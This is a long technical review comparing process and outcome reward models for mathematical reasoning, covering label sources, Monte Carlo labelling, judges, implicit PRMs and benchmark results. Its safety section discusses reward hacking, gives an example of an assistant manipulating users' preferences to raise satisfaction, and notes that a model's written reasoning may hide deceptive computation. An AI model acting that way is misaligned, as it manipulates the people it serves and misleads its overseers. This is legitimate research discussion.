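The table gives the final-answer error when the trained generator writes one solution greedily (always taking the most likely next token), when majority voting picks from 96 samples, and when a reward model picks from them. The last column gives the trace error of the solutions the reward model picked.

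| Reward in training | One greedy solution | Majority voting | Reward model | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% (PRM) | 3.5% |
| Final answer | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% (ORM) | 3.7% |
| ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% (ORM) | 3.4% |
| PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% (PRM) | 3.8% |

The ORM and PRM rewards gave nearly the same results once there were 96 samples to choose from. Both beat the final-answer reward, which is surprising because an ORM only imperfectly predicts whether the final answer is correct. The proposed explanation is again that the ORM tends to pick solutions with sound reasoning, while a final-answer reward accepts any solution that ends correctly.

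The ORM's lower error on a single greedy solution, 31.2% against 34.4%, doesn't show that outcome labels are better, because the search changed along with the labels. Choosing step by step at test time raised the PRM's final-answer error by about a percentage point, often because all 96 candidates for the next step made the same mistake. Building the training solutions this way may therefore have limited the PRM-trained generator's performance. The team also used test error to pick the best of five training rounds, which makes all three rewards look slightly better than they are.

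The choice of reward mattered more for the generator that started from five worked examples. With an outcome reward model (ORM) selecting the solutions in both cases, training on the ORM's scores rather than on final answers reduced final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8% and trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. This system used no step labels. On grade-school problems, a good ORM therefore provided most of the benefit expected from step labels.

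### A larger difference on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues found much larger differences between methods on their 500 MATH test problems. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem, the PRM gave the correct answer on 78.2%, the ORM on 72.4% and majority voting on 69.6%. The PRM got 29 more problems right than the ORM, which got only 14 more right than majority voting.

The PRM outperformed the ORM at every number of samples, and the gap widened as the number grew. We would expect this if the ORM is more likely to score a wrong solution above every correct one. Suppose, hypothetically, that one wrong solution in 200 outscores every correct one under the ORM, and one in 20,000 does under the PRM. Among ten wrong solutions, the chance of at least one such error is about 5% with the ORM and about 0.05% with the PRM. Among a thousand, it is over 99% with the ORM and still only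 about 5% with the PRM.

In an appendix, Lightman and colleagues divide the test problems into five equal groups by the generator's pass rate. The PRM outperformed the ORM in all five. On the easiest fifth, the PRM's accuracy held steady as the number of samples grew, while the ORM's fell slightly because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it overrated. Extra samples helped most on the hardest fifth, where a correct solution may not turn up in the first hundred attempts. The PRM's lead on the easy problems suggests that step labels help even when problems are easy for the generator. However, the comparison uses only one generator, so it shows how the benefit varies across problems but not across models.

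To check that the result wasn't due to memorized test problems, the team used questions from exams published after GPT-4's pretraining data was compiled. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
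| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although its step labels covered only mathematics. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions, where voting did badly. The PRM beat the ORM there by 4.1 points, or three or four questions, so these exams provide little evidence about whether step labels help more on harder problems.

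Comparing these large models does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the ORM's training set was much larger and the PRM's was more carefully chosen. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second experiment on smaller models to address it.

### Three kinds of label on the same solutions

The small base models were pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. A small generator produced 1 to 200 solutions per problem, and the team trained reward models on these with three kinds of label. The large PRM supplied the step labels in place of people.

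The large PRM marked a step as wrong if it gave the "negative" label a probability above 20%. Lightman and colleagues call this threshold arbitrary, but they set it below 50% because the large PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels. Step labels stopped at the first wrong step, as the human labels had. The large PRM also supplied outcome labels, labelling a solution correct only if it had marked no step as wrong.

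For three solutions to the fraction problem, the labels would look like this, assuming that the large PRM catches both mistakes.

| Solution | Final-answer check | Outcome label from the large PRM | Step labels from the large PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step right, ends in 14 | Correct | Correct | All steps correct |
| Bracket error in step 5, ends in 7 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Steps 1 to 4 correct, step 5 wrong |
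| Drops a minus sign, ends in 14 | Correct | Incorrect | Correct up to the dropped sign, then wrong |

This design separates two advantages of step labels. Unlike the final-answer check, the large PRM's outcome label doesn't credit solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step labels then add only the location of the mistake.

When the reward models chose among 500 solutions, step labels beat both kinds of outcome label at every training-set size, and outcome labels from the large PRM were noticeably better than those from final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues regard the large PRM's outcome labels as the more relevant baseline, since trace errors may be unusually common on MATH, but they leave readers to decide. The test compared final answers with the known ones, so agreeing with the large PRM that supplied its training labels did not in itself raise the small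 PRM's score.

The experiment uses the same number of solutions for both kinds of label but does not equalize the cost of labelling them. This comparison is fair if people must judge solutions without an answer key, since marking the first mistake then takes little extra work. With an answer key, final-answer labels cost almost nothing, so a developer could afford far more of them.

The team used the same set-up to estimate the benefit of labelling convincing errors. They trained a small selection model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. Of the solutions they chose for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. They estimated the 2.6-fold reduction in labels by comparing the slopes of the two accuracy curves. The largest set fell a little below the trend, probably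 because choosing 200 solutions from 1,000 leaves less room to be selective.

This estimate helps in comparing the large models, whose training sets differed. If the same factor applied to them, the PRM's 75,000 selected solutions would be equivalent to about 195,000 random ones. The ORM would still have had about six times as many, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the PRM's lead.

### Whether the amount of labelling explains the difference

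Lightman and colleagues think their result appears to conflict with DeepMind's because they used many more step labels. In their small-scale results, a PRM trained on few solutions performs about as well as an ORM trained on many, which resembles DeepMind's comparison. With more step labels, the PRM outperforms the ORM.

The quantities fit this explanation.

| Experiment | Solutions with step labels | Solutions with outcome labels | PRM's lead in final answers |
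|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, GSM8K | 1,560 | About 680,000 | 0.7 points |
| OpenAI, large models, MATH | About 75,000 | About 1.2 million | 5.8 points |
| OpenAI, small models, MATH | 1 to 200 per problem | The same solutions | Ahead at every size |

DeepMind's ORM used over 400 times as many training solutions as its PRM, whereas OpenAI's large ORM used 16 times as many. In DeepMind's case, 1,560 solutions were unlikely to make a big difference on top of 680,000.

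The two papers give opposite accounts of which method needed less labelling in the DeepMind result. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision reached similar accuracy with less data, while Uesato and colleagues write that outcome supervision did so with less labelling. The PRM did need fewer labelled solutions of its own, but its training started from the trained ORM. Uesato and colleagues' claim is about the generators, for which an answer key supplies one to four tokens per question and a written solution supplies hundreds.

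The small-scale curves don't extend down to DeepMind's amount of data, though. Their smallest size, one solution for each MATH training problem, would be at least 7,500 solutions, about five times the 1,560 that DeepMind annotated. Even at that size, step labels did better than outcome labels on the same solutions. The curves support the general idea that quantity matters, but applying them to DeepMind's result means assuming that they hold for fewer solutions, a different problem set and a PRM that starts from an ORM.

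Problem difficulty is a rival explanation that neither study tests. Outcome labels are less informative on hard problems, and some solutions labelled correct reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. On GSM8K, DeepMind's ORM learned to identify sound steps from outcome labels alone. Both OpenAI experiments used MATH, so they can't show whether 75,000 solutions with step labels would have helped much on GSM8K. The PRM's lead on the easiest fifth of MATH is some evidence that difficulty isn't the full explanation, but it comes from the large-model comparison, in which the PRM and ORM had mismatched training sets.

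Lightman and colleagues point out that their small models also benefited from step labels, so a large base model isn't necessary. This holds for both the generator and the reward model, at least at the size they tested. It is hard to say how weak those models were compared with DeepMind's, because OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report doesn't disclose the model's training compute.

But the small models learned from labels produced by a very capable model, the GPT-4-based PRM. Labels from a model as weak as themselves might be less accurate, and label quality can matter a lot. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, PRMs that score steps directly got much worse at judging solutions. The small-scale experiment therefore shows that weak models can use step labels, but not whether they can do without a strong labeller.

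We also cannot compare the size of the benefit at the two scales, because the OpenAI team's large and small experiments differed in the generator, the reward model, the mathematical pretraining text, the source of the labels, the selection of solutions and the number of samples at test time. No experiment in either paper varied the size of the base model while holding the data fixed. The results are therefore consistent with a benefit that grows, shrinks or stays the same as the base model becomes more capable.

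### Later tests with more than one model size

Lee and colleagues trained ORMs and PRMs on PRM800K from two base models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and used them to choose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator. People labeled the steps, and the outcome label was whether every step was correct. The PRM beat the ORM on GSM8K and MATH, and at 1.5 billion parameters the ORM did worse than majority voting.

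Step labels therefore helped a small reward model even when they didn't come from a large PRM. The ORM fell below majority voting only at the smaller size, so the smaller model may have depended more on step labels, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The training data may also have put the ORM at a disadvantage, because most solutions in PRM800K are wrong even though most of their steps are correct.

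*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with larger reward models. It compared ORMs and PRMs with 9 and 32 billion parameters, using step labels generated by a model. At both sizes, the PRM was better at choosing among 64 solutions to each of the same 500 MATH problems. Together, the two studies find an advantage for step labels in mathematics with reward models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both varied only the reward model and used generators of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they did not test whether the advantage holds for much stronger generators.

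One result from Lee and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They tested how well reward models predict whether the final answer is right on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made the ORMs better at this and the PRMs worse. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of PRMs, which learn to reject a solution at its first mistake and so miss later recoveries. That is a problem if the solution later corrects the mistake. If it doesn't, the test penalizes the larger PRM for correctly detecting the wrong step.

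*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains PRMs on step labels and final-answer labels together. With the training data fixed, the combination beat step labels alone for every base model tested between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding more final-answer labels, up to nine for each step-labelled example, brought further gains when the PRM guided a search or supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. These results suggest that the two kinds of label complement each other across this range of model sizes, so a team with few step labels and a large answer key could benefit from using both. DeepMind used an early version of this idea when it started its PRM from an ORM.

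### The safety argument

Both teams were also interested in process supervision for AI safety reasons. Rewarding outcomes encourages whatever produces a good outcome, including unintended ways of exploiting the measurement, while rewarding steps encourages reasoning that people have approved. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision makes a model's reasoning easier to interpret and is inherently safer, because it rewards the desired behavior directly instead of using results as a stand-in.

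Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximize its users' overall satisfaction, which might learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead judge each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant could still influence their preferences, but training would not encourage this.

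Safer methods sometimes make a system perform worse, and researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Companies under pressure to release the most capable model may refuse to accept it. Because the PRM beat the ORM on final answers, Lightman and colleagues say process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", and they hope this will encourage others to adopt it. They add that nobody knows how far the result extends beyond mathematics, and OpenAI's announcement limits the claim to "at least in the math domain". The term also covers only performance, not the substantial expense of paying people to label 800,000 steps.

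The experiments support the claim about performance much better than the claim about safety. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of OpenAI's announcement objected that the results concern capabilities and connect to safety only by analogy. The objection seems fair, because the team measured final answers and never trained a generator on the PRM's scores, so they couldn't observe whether such training leads to reasoning that people would endorse.

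The trace errors DeepMind measured are more direct evidence, but they are mixed. Rewarding only final answers led to noticeably worse reasoning when the generator hadn't first imitated human solutions. But a generator trained on ORM scores had a trace error of 3.4%, against 3.8% for one trained on PRM scores, so human step labels brought no measurable improvement over a learned outcome reward. Uesato and colleagues expect step-level and final-answer supervision to differ more outside mathematics, which these experiments didn't cover, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer in mathematics, whereas manipulating a user may well raise the satisfaction they report.

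Step-level feedback is also harder to provide there, because people can reward good steps only if they understand the task. The same paper notes that judging each decision in the design of a computer chip takes expert knowledge, while measuring the finished chip's power use does not. It also cautions that a model's written steps may not reflect the computation that produces its answer, particularly where the model might have reason to deceive. In that case, approving every written step would not guarantee that the underlying reasoning is sound.

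The performance advantage of PRMs over ORMs has so far been less reliable outside mathematics. Hou and colleagues trained two PRMs with step labels only for mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller PRM did worse than the ORM and the larger one did better. On programming problems, the smaller PRM did better than the ORM and the larger one did worse. Lee and colleagues trained on 14 subjects, from law to engineering, and found that PRMs and ORMs that score solutions directly did about equally well.

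They suggest that long solutions are part of the reason. If a PRM's score is a product of step scores, its logarithm is a sum, so an error in any step score carries through to the total. They prove that, under their assumptions, the expected squared error is at least (σ² − 2kρ)T, where T is the number of steps, σ² is the minimum average error variance per step, and 2kρ allows for errors in nearby steps that partly cancel. An ORM makes a single prediction, so its error need not grow with T. The step labels are another possible reason. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced them in all 14 subjects because expert annotation would have been expensive, and its mistakes may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra detail.

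## Step labels made by models and how they depend on the labelling model

Few research groups can pay people to label 800,000 steps, so many PRMs learn from another model's labels, including its mistakes. The evidence is mixed on whether a more capable labelling model makes fewer mistakes with the most common labelling method.

### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

The most common method needs only problems with known answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, they gave a completion model the problem and the solution up to that step, and had it finish the solution N times. If c of the N completions reach the known answer, the step can get either of two labels:

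soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

Soft and hard labels are both Monte Carlo labels, because they estimate a probability from random samples. In the wrong solution to the fraction problem, suppose that seven of eight completions from step 3 end in 14. One of eight completions from step 5 also ends in 14, because the completion model happened to correct the bracket error. The soft labels are 0.875 and 0.125. The hard labels are both 1, so the hard rule marks step 5 as correct even though it is wrong.

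To build its dataset, Math-Shepherd used Llemma-7B, an open model pretrained on mathematics, to complete each partial solution eight times. The dataset has about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. On MATH, a PRM trained on these labels was better at choosing among solutions from an open Llama model than a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having about four times as much data and to the PRM800K solutions coming from GPT-4, which makes different mistakes from the Llama model.

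Labelling steps with completions takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 completions, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that building a PRM this way takes about 39 times as much computation as training an ORM.

In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of completions needed by using a binary search. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, repeatedly halves the solution to find only the first error. In the six-step fraction solution, it would first test step 3. Some completions from there succeed, so the error must be in steps 4 to 6. It would then test step 5, from which no completions succeed, and step 4, from which some do, so step 5 is the first error. The search takes 24 completions, whereas testing each of the first five steps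 would take 40. With k completions per test and M steps, the number of completions grows as k log M instead of kM, so the reduction is greatest for long solutions.

OmegaPRM also saves the completions and searches them for errors, which produces a tree of solutions that share their opening steps. It chooses the next completion to search partly by a score:

Q = α^(1 − MC) × β^(length / L)

MC is the success rate from the point where the completion branches off, L is a constant, and α and β are constants no greater than 1. The algorithm applies this score to completions with wrong answers, and favors short ones that start from a point where the model usually succeeds. The model could have avoided these mistakes, which is much the same reason OpenAI's labelling team looked for convincing wrong answers. The method produced 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

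The binary search relies on every test being correct, so a single wrong result can put the error at the wrong step. If one completion reaches the right answer despite the bracket error in step 5, the search treats the first five steps as correct and marks step 6 as the error.

### Strong and weak completion models make different mistakes

If a completion model has probability p of reaching the right answer from a step, the hard rule labels that step correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

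If a fairly strong completion model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 1 − 0.8^8 = 0.83, so the step will probably get the label "correct". If a weaker model can finish a hard problem from a correct step only 5% of the time, the chance that all eight completions fail is 0.95^8 = 0.66, so the step will probably get the label "wrong".

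Changing the number of completions reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

| Completions per step | Chance of labelling the wrong step correct (20% recovery) | Chance of labelling the correct step wrong (5% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 32 | over 0.99 | 0.19 |

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared their labels with hard labels produced using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With four completions per step, the two sets agreed 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions, which they attributed to some completions recovering from wrong steps.

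In the same test, larger completion models gave better labels. Removing the tested questions from the completion model's training set made its labels much worse. A completion model therefore seems to need to be good at the particular problems it labels, and having already seen their solutions helps.

Newer models don't show such a clear benefit from size. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 completion models with human labels from PRM800K and reports an F1 score for the model-generated labels (here the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1). The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model specialized in mathematics, scored highest at 0.698. General-purpose chat models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.521, 0.551 and 0.549.

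The mathematical and general models differ in training as well as size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stronger completion model simply gives better labels. One possible explanation is that the models of 2023 rarely went back to fix a mistake, so greater ability mostly helped them finish correct partial solutions. Newer models revise their work more often, and every successful revision makes a wrong step look correct.

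### Asking a judge

A judge is a language model that reads the solution and marks each step as right or wrong. It assesses the step itself, so the label should not change if the solution later recovers from an error. But the judge has to be able to follow the mathematics.

A reference solution makes the judge's work easier. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model match each step to the relevant parts of a known solution, explain its assessment and then label the step, all in one pass. Monte Carlo labelling used 2.3 times as many tokens on MATH. The researchers checked labels by hand for 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 MATH solutions. The two methods were about equally accurate, at 87.5% for the judge and 87.3% for Monte Carlo on GSM8K, and 76.2% and 76.4% respectively on MATH.

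Their mistakes were nearly opposite, however. The figures below are for steps that match a single step of the reference solution.

| Labelling method | Correct steps labelled correct | Wrong steps labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 67% | 85% |
| Judge with a reference solution | 84% | 70% |

The Monte Carlo method missed a third of the correct steps, as we would expect when the completion model often fails to finish a solution that starts well. It missed about half of the correct steps that correspond to several steps of the reference. The judge was more likely to accept a wrong step.

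In the largest comparison of labels, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained four PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and tested them on ProcessBench. Two of the PRMs were trained on the same 860,000 solutions and differed only in the labelling method. One set of labels came from eight completions per step, and the other from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acting as a judge.

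| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

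Monte Carlo labels produced the best PRM for grade-school problems, but on olympiad problems that PRM did much worse than the one trained on the judge's labels. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54% of correct solutions and caught 12% of the real errors, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95% and caught 22%. The low acceptance rate fits the 5% example above. When problems are hard for the completion model, correct steps often lead to failed completions, and a PRM trained on those failures may learn to reject difficult but valid reasoning.

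The advantage of human labels is harder to interpret because PRM800K also has different problems, and GPT-4 wrote its solutions. Still, the PRM trained on PRM800K did best on the two olympiad sets, even though people had labelled only MATH problems and it had less than a third as many samples as the Qwen data. The Qwen team evidently counts samples differently from OpenAI, which reported 75,000 solutions.

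When the same PRMs chose among eight sampled solutions, the order of the last three rows reversed, but the scores were within a point of each other and best-of-N has its own biases.

The choice of judge also matters, and a model's skill at solving problems doesn't reliably predict how well it judges steps. When Zhang and colleagues ran some judges directly on ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an average F1 of 61.2, while the mathematics-specialized model of the same size had 45.5.

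### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Monte Carlo labelling and a judge tend to make different mistakes, so a label is more likely to be correct when they agree. Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on the filtered set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

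Discarding so much data can make the remaining labels more accurate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each method labels 75% of solutions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are then right on 56% of solutions and both wrong on 6%, though when both are wrong they may still disagree about where the error is. So at least 90% of the solutions they agree on have the right label. The gain would be smaller if both methods failed on the same hard problems.

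The Qwen team later built a set of three million samples, half of which passed the filter. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they trained with this procedure and released reached the F1 of 73.5 mentioned earlier. The 72-billion-parameter judge that helped label its data scored 61.2, so a PRM can become better at finding errors than its judge.

After filtering, PRMs trained on hard labels clearly outperformed those trained on soft labels, both on ProcessBench and at choosing among solutions. Wang and colleagues had found little difference between the two, and the Qwen team found the same on their unfiltered data. A soft label gives a correct step a score below 1 whenever some completions fail, which makes correct steps harder to distinguish from wrong ones. Soft labels based on eight completions are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points when the true success rate is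 50%.

The team then tried stricter versions of the hard rule on the three million unfiltered samples, raising the success rate that a step needed to count as correct. Results got worse as the threshold rose, and the most lenient rule, which requires only one success in eight, worked best. That rule easily accepts wrong steps, but stricter rules reject many correct ones. If the completion model can reach the right answer from a correct step half the time, the step has a 99.6% chance of at least one success in eight, but only a 36% chance of five or more. The result suggests that, for these models and problems, labelling correct steps as wrong did more damage than labelling wrong steps as correct. The lenient rule's mistakes may still do harm, but raising the threshold is a poor way to remove them.

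### The same labels on two base models

One comparison suggests that a more capable base model doesn't make up for poor labels. Wang and colleagues released a PRM built on Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model, and trained on the Math-Shepherd data. Its average F1 on ProcessBench is 31.5. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a much better mathematical model, on the same data and got 28.9.

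The average combines a gain on GSM8K with a loss on Omni-MATH. The Qwen version scored higher on GSM8K, at 62.5 against 47.9, but much lower on Omni-MATH, at 7.7 against 23.8, because it accepted almost everything. The Math-Shepherd labels cover only GSM8K and MATH problems, so the better base model may have learned those labels well without learning to find errors in harder problems.

The training recipes also differ, so the gap of 2.6 points is hard to interpret by itself. The original PRM predicts one of two special tokens after each step, whereas the Qwen version has a separate scoring layer. The Qwen team's usual recipe also drops all steps after the first error. Either difference could change how readily a PRM accepts a solution. The labels have a much larger effect. With the Qwen base model held fixed, average F1 ranged from 28.9 with the Math-Shepherd data to 56.5 with PRM800K, although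 the datasets also differed in their solutions.

### Correcting noisy labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to repair Monte Carlo labels instead of discarding them, in two stages, one for each kind of mistake.

The first stage deals with recoveries. A judge checks every completion that reached the right answer and counts it as a failure if a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled. In the fraction problem, a completion that repairs the bracket error would no longer count in favor of step 5. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, label F1 rose for all seven completion models. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, it rose from 0.521 to 0.685. A 14-billion-parameter judge was no better overall, so spotting a correction seems to take less ability than checking the mathematics from scratch.

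The second stage is mainly for correct steps from which the completion model failed to finish the solution. The team trains a PRM on the cleaned labels and has it score its own training data. Where the score and the label differ by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and the team trains again. They repeat this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The procedure relies on the PRM being right more often than the label when the two differ widely. That is plausible after the first stage has removed many bad labels, but a PRM could reinforce its own errors this way.

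The experiment used 128,000 solutions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen completion model and a PRM of the same size.

| Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 |
| After removing self-corrections | 44.3 |
| After three rounds of refinement | 57.4 |

The middle figure may be slightly too low. Recomputing it from the paper's accuracies on flawed and correct solutions gives about 47, which would mean the first stage accounted for slightly more of the gain.

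One of the paper's examples asks for the prime factors of 10101. One step of the solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels gave this step 89 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 36.

The final PRM roughly matches one trained on human labels, but it scores well below the Qwen team's PRM, which reached 73.5 using more than ten times as much data. The largest PRM in the experiments had 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a larger one would gain from the same corrections.

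### Step rewards from outcome labels

Some methods compute step scores from a language model's probabilities instead of using completions. The survey by Zheng and colleagues classifies many of them as implicit PRMs, along with simpler approaches such as *FreePRM* (2025), which assigns provisional step labels based on whether the final answer is correct.

The best-known version comes from Yuan and colleagues. They train an ORM on final-answer labels, but define its score for a whole solution y as a log-likelihood ratio between two language models:

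r(y) = β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training would write the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises r for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and each step has its own share:

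r_t = Σ β log [π_θ(y_i | y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | y_<i)], summed over the tokens y_i in step t

Suppose that in step 5 of the fraction problem the reference model gives the wrong "7" a probability of 0.40, and outcome training has reduced this to 0.10. With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, that token contributes 0.05 × log(0.25) = −0.07. If training has raised the probability of the correct "14" from 0.55 to 0.85, writing that instead would contribute +0.02, and neither calculation requires a label for the step.

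The sum of the step rewards up to step t, written q_t, has a precise meaning:

q_t = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

The average E is over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution from step t. The result holds because exp(r(y)/β) equals π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), so averaging over the reference model's continuations cancels its probabilities for the rest of the solution. This leaves the ratio for the steps so far, times the sum of π_θ's probabilities for every possible continuation, and that sum is 1.

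For a given r, this quantity lies between the average reward over continuations, which corresponds to the soft Monte Carlo label, and the highest reward, which corresponds to the hard label. It approaches the average when β is large and the highest when β is near zero. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value in between should be more accurate, since the hard label is too generous and the soft label is too harsh when the completion model is weak.

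The proof offers limited reassurance because the equation holds for any two language models, however badly trained. It guarantees that q_t summarizes the learned reward r, but r may not reflect which solutions are good. The average is also taken over the reference model's continuations, so that model's ability still matters.

The method did well at choosing solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and tested it on MATH with three generators. The best version averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their reproduction of Math-Shepherd on the same data. Using the Llama model's probabilities before any reward training gave 45.8%, so the model already contained much of the useful information.

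Adding Monte Carlo step labels in a second round of training brought no improvement. The authors caution that this does not show step labels are useless, because their labels were noisy and a different training method might have used them better.

Training a model to score solutions also made it worse at solving problems itself. The best implicit PRM solved 25.8% of the test problems, down from 45.2% before training. The one version that became slightly better at solving problems was the worst at scoring solutions.

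Implicit PRMs are also weak at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two with 7 billion parameters, which averaged 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench and rejected more than half of the correct GSM8K solutions. A sum of small probability shifts can apparently rank whole solutions fairly well without locating their errors.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use probabilities to produce explicit step labels, then train an ordinary PRM on them. A step's label is the change it causes in the log-probability of the right answer, minus the average change for several plausible wrong answers. For example, suppose step 5 lowers the probability of the right answer, 14, from 0.30 to 0.10 and raises that of a wrong answer, 7, from 0.10 to 0.50. If 7 is the only wrong answer used, the label is log(1/3) − log(5) = −2.7.

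This labelling method took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than Monte Carlo labelling. A 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on its labels averaged 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 when trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same 80,000 solutions. Using Monte Carlo labels for the first step raised the average from 34.6 to 36.8. A more compute-intensive Monte Carlo variant, which also rewards a rise in another model's chance of success, reached 36.6.

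The method depends on a labelling model that can already sometimes reach the correct answer. Lee, Hong and Lee found that labels for early steps were noisy because the model was still too uncertain. They also left out extremely difficult problems, where the reward for every step can be zero.

### Training without labels or answers

Gadetsky and colleagues use neither step labels nor known answers. Given a solution and a guess about its first wrong step, they insert a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the suspected one. They then judge how plausible the guess is from the probabilities a language model assigns to those signs.

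A single solution gives a weak signal, so the method puts several marked solutions in one long text, where the model can use the earlier ones as examples when it assesses the later ones. Reinforcement learning trains the PRM to propose error positions that make the whole set plausible. The method needed a correction because the plausibility score could become very high when every solution's error was marked at the same position, whether or not the marks were right.

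The team used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to compute the plausibility scores and as the base of the PRM. The comparison below is with the same model judging each solution separately, using the same kind of probability.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each solution separately | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| PRM trained without labels | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

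The gains are largest on the two olympiad sets. The average F1 of 48.4 is still below the 56.5 that the Qwen team got by training a smaller, mathematics-specialized model on PRM800K's human labels. When choosing among eight solutions, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1%, and an otherwise identical PRM trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. Six other PRMs and two implicit ones all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test hardly distinguishes between them.

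The training solutions came from PRM800K with the labels removed. OpenAI had selected many of those solutions with a PRM trained on human labels, so human supervision still influenced which mistakes the new PRM was trained on. Solutions sampled without this selection might contain fewer errors that are useful for training.

Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a base model that can meaningfully judge correctness. Agreement across many solutions can reduce random mistakes, but it can't correct an error the model makes consistently. The researchers suggest using a more capable model to compute the scores and a smaller one as the PRM. The PRM would then take less compute to run, but its training would depend on the stronger model's judgment.

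## Theory of what a step reward adds for weak and strong models

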